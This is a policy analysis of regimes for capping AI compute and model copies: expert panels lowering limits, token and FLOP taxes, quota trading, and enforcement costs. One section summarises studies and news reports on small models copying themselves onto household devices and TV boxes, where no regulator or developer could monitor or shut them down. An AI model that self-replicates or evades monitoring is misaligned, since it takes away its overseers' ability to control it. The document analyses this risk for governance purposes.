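*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to revise training limits as software improves, which could also apply to inference. An expert panel would meet regularly and have the power to act quickly, much as the European Commission can update the thresholds in the EU AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. The panel would rely on a broad set of capability tests, and the limit would fall when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model had needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

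In a combined scheme, the panel would lower m and B by the same factor and leave K alone, since better software does not change how many copies there are. This would hurt operators that were slow to adopt new methods. If efficiency improved 3.22-fold a year and the panel lowered the limits to match, an operator whose software stayed the same would lose 69% of its output in the first year.

The limits would also soon apply to ordinary hardware. A quota of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second is about ten H100s at full speed by Aguirre's conversion, and after two years of cuts at that rate it would be about one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could raise effective compute about a trillionfold, possibly more. That estimate is for training, and inference may have less room to improve, but even a small part of such a gain would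 push the quota below what a single chip can do. Aguirre expects a similar problem and accepts that compute may eventually become largely irrelevant as a basis for regulation.

### Charging for size

Governments could also charge for size instead of forbidding it. Suppose the charge for each token is proportional to cᵍ, where c is the compute behind the token and the regulator chooses g. If g is 0, every token costs the same, as under a token tax. If g is 1, the charge is a tax on FLOP. Above 1, larger models pay more for each operation. If the lineage with 1,000 small copies switches to copies 100 times larger at the same speed, its bill changes as follows:

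| Charge per token | 1,000 large copies | 10 large copies |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every model (g = 0) | No change | One hundredth |
| In proportion to compute (g = 1) | 100 times | No change |
| Compute to the power 1.5 (g = 1.5) | 1,000 times | 10 times |

A token tax therefore has the same loophole as a token cap. *Position* (2026) still prefers it to a FLOP tax, because the tax is meant to capture the economic value that AI displaces. If a provider needs fewer operations to write a website's code, a FLOP tax raises less revenue, but a token tax raises the same amount. The paper acknowledges that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a token tax also misses most training. A tax on purchases of data-centre compute would cover more of it, and if set as a percentage of the price, the tax would rise with the value of the compute.

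Charges leave the quantity of AI uncertain, because a lineage that earns enough can pay and keep growing. They also do less than caps to slow selection. Suppose lineages A and B start at equal size, A doubles its compute each period, and B stays the same size. If a flat charge halves the growth factor of both, A stays the same size and B shrinks by half. A's share still rises from one half to two-thirds in the first period, as it would without the charge. In the Price equation, the charge halves both the covariance and the average growth, so it cancels out. A charge would slow selection between lineages only if its rate rose with a lineage's total use.

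A charge in one country may also drive data centres to another. Bornstein and Bedi raise this objection to a proposed tax on data centres' electricity, and it applies as much to a tax on FLOP.

### Trading quotas

Bornstein and Bedi propose cap-and-trade for the computation that companies use to run AI. Under cap-and-trade, a government hands out a fixed number of allowances, companies buy and sell them, and any company that exceeds its allowances pays a heavy penalty. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and let academics and small companies profit from being efficient. A scheme meant to limit replication would have to be stricter about how it distributed the allowances.

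They describe two common ways to distribute free allowances. Under *grandfathering*, each company gets a fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 90%, a lineage that used 10¹⁶ FLOP per second gets 9 × 10¹⁵. Every lineage shrinks by the same proportion, so their shares stay the same until somebody trades, and selection between them stops. But the largest lineages keep their lead, and operators who expect the scheme have a reason to grow before it starts, as British Columbia's canneries did to get more salmon licences.

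*Benchmarking* instead gives each company enough allowances for its current output at a standard level of efficiency. If the standard is 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a lineage that doubles its output of tokens gets twice the allowance. Carbon markets often leave output uncapped in this way so that companies don't move abroad. For AI, benchmarking would encourage operators to make copies efficient without limiting how many they run.

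Trading then moves compute to the operators who will pay most for it, usually those who can earn most from it. If fitness is measured in compute, this is a form of selection, and one lineage could end up with most of the quota. A limit on holdings, like the 1% limit on most halibut boats, would help. If no lineage could hold more than 1% of the allowances, a fully used quota would be split among at least 100 lineages. But the owner of a successful model could get round the limit by training a second one from scratch, unless the regulator added together the holdings of all lineages under common control.

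### Systems outside every meter

These rules all require someone to see either the copies or the chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examined whether a model could spread on cheap household devices where nobody would see it. This is the Anthropic study whose eight-machine test Blycha and colleagues cite. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. In simplified tests, the larger open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect such a system to spread slowly, taking days to double.

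*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the eight machines were cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the machines did not ask for a password. These are good reasons to doubt that small models will spread in the wild within months, but a cap would be no easier to apply to a model that did.

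A separate experiment shows how little hardware such a model needs. The researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that the model generated less than half a token per second. She adds that criminals have already assembled a network of two million devices, and that a network of this size would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s.

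Such a network would exceed the count cap by a much larger factor than the compute cap. At 15 devices per copy, two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies, which is 133 times a count cap of 1,000. At half a token per second each, those copies would write at most 67,000 tokens per second, not much more than the example lineage's 50,000. The network's computing power would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is four times the example's compute cap but a twenty-fifth of the level at which Aguirre would require a report.

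In practice, neither cap would stop it. Nobody would register the copies, and the developer of an open model does not know who is running it. Large models have to run in data centres, where developers can monitor them and shut them down, but there is no central point at which to measure or stop a small model on household devices. *Beyond Training* treats consumer hardware as a gap in the coverage of every monitoring method it rates. Periodic audits would also be slow. If the copies doubled every three days, their number would grow 25-fold between the fortnightly reports that Dean and Larsen suggest.

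Caps on compute may even make this problem worse, because they reward developers for getting more out of less hardware. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US export controls on chips have had a similar effect in China, arguably encouraging DeepSeek and other developers to build more efficient models. If a strict size limit had the same effect, small models would improve faster, including those that can run on a few TV boxes.

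Stanciuc reports that internet providers could also detect and isolate infected devices, since these would send large files to devices they do not normally communicate with. Better security on cheap devices would help more than a tighter cap, because it would work whether or not the model belonged to a registered lineage.

### What enforcement costs

One drawback of a cap is the loss of privacy. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users more than monitoring training runs does. To enforce a compute cap, a regulator needs only totals, and Aguirre says that oversight could be limited to measurements from the hardware, with no access to data or models. But if a lineage cap counts distilled models as descendants, the regulator also has to find out what customers do with the model's answers, which is much more intrusive than measuring total compute.

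A cap also gives somebody the power to switch off other people's computers. A government that licensed inference could use the system against a rival company or a newspaper. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his scheme would look much like nationalising computation, though he considers that safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself. He suggests that several authorities could share control of the chips. If permission needed three signatures out of five, two authorities could not license a system or shut one down on their own. A compute cap would also limit the power of the handful of companies that, as Bornstein and Bedi point out, already control most of the hardware for leading models.

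These costs depend heavily on how low the cap is. Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second applies to clusters of about 1,000 H100s, worth roughly $30 million at the $30,000 per chip that Bornstein and Bedi give. Few organisations own that many, and inspectors could visit them all. But a lineage just below the threshold could run 100,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model without anyone having to report them. To enforce a cap of 1,000 copies, the regulator would have to track every group of ten H100s, including those in universities and hospitals.

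A high cap is therefore much easier to enforce, and it provides most of the benefit if the aim is to stop one lineage from becoming very powerful. It does little to limit selection among smaller lineages, which could grow at different rates for years before any of them reached the cap. A low cap would slow that selection, but the regulator would have to monitor small groups of chips, and eventually single chips as it lowered the cap to keep pace with better software.
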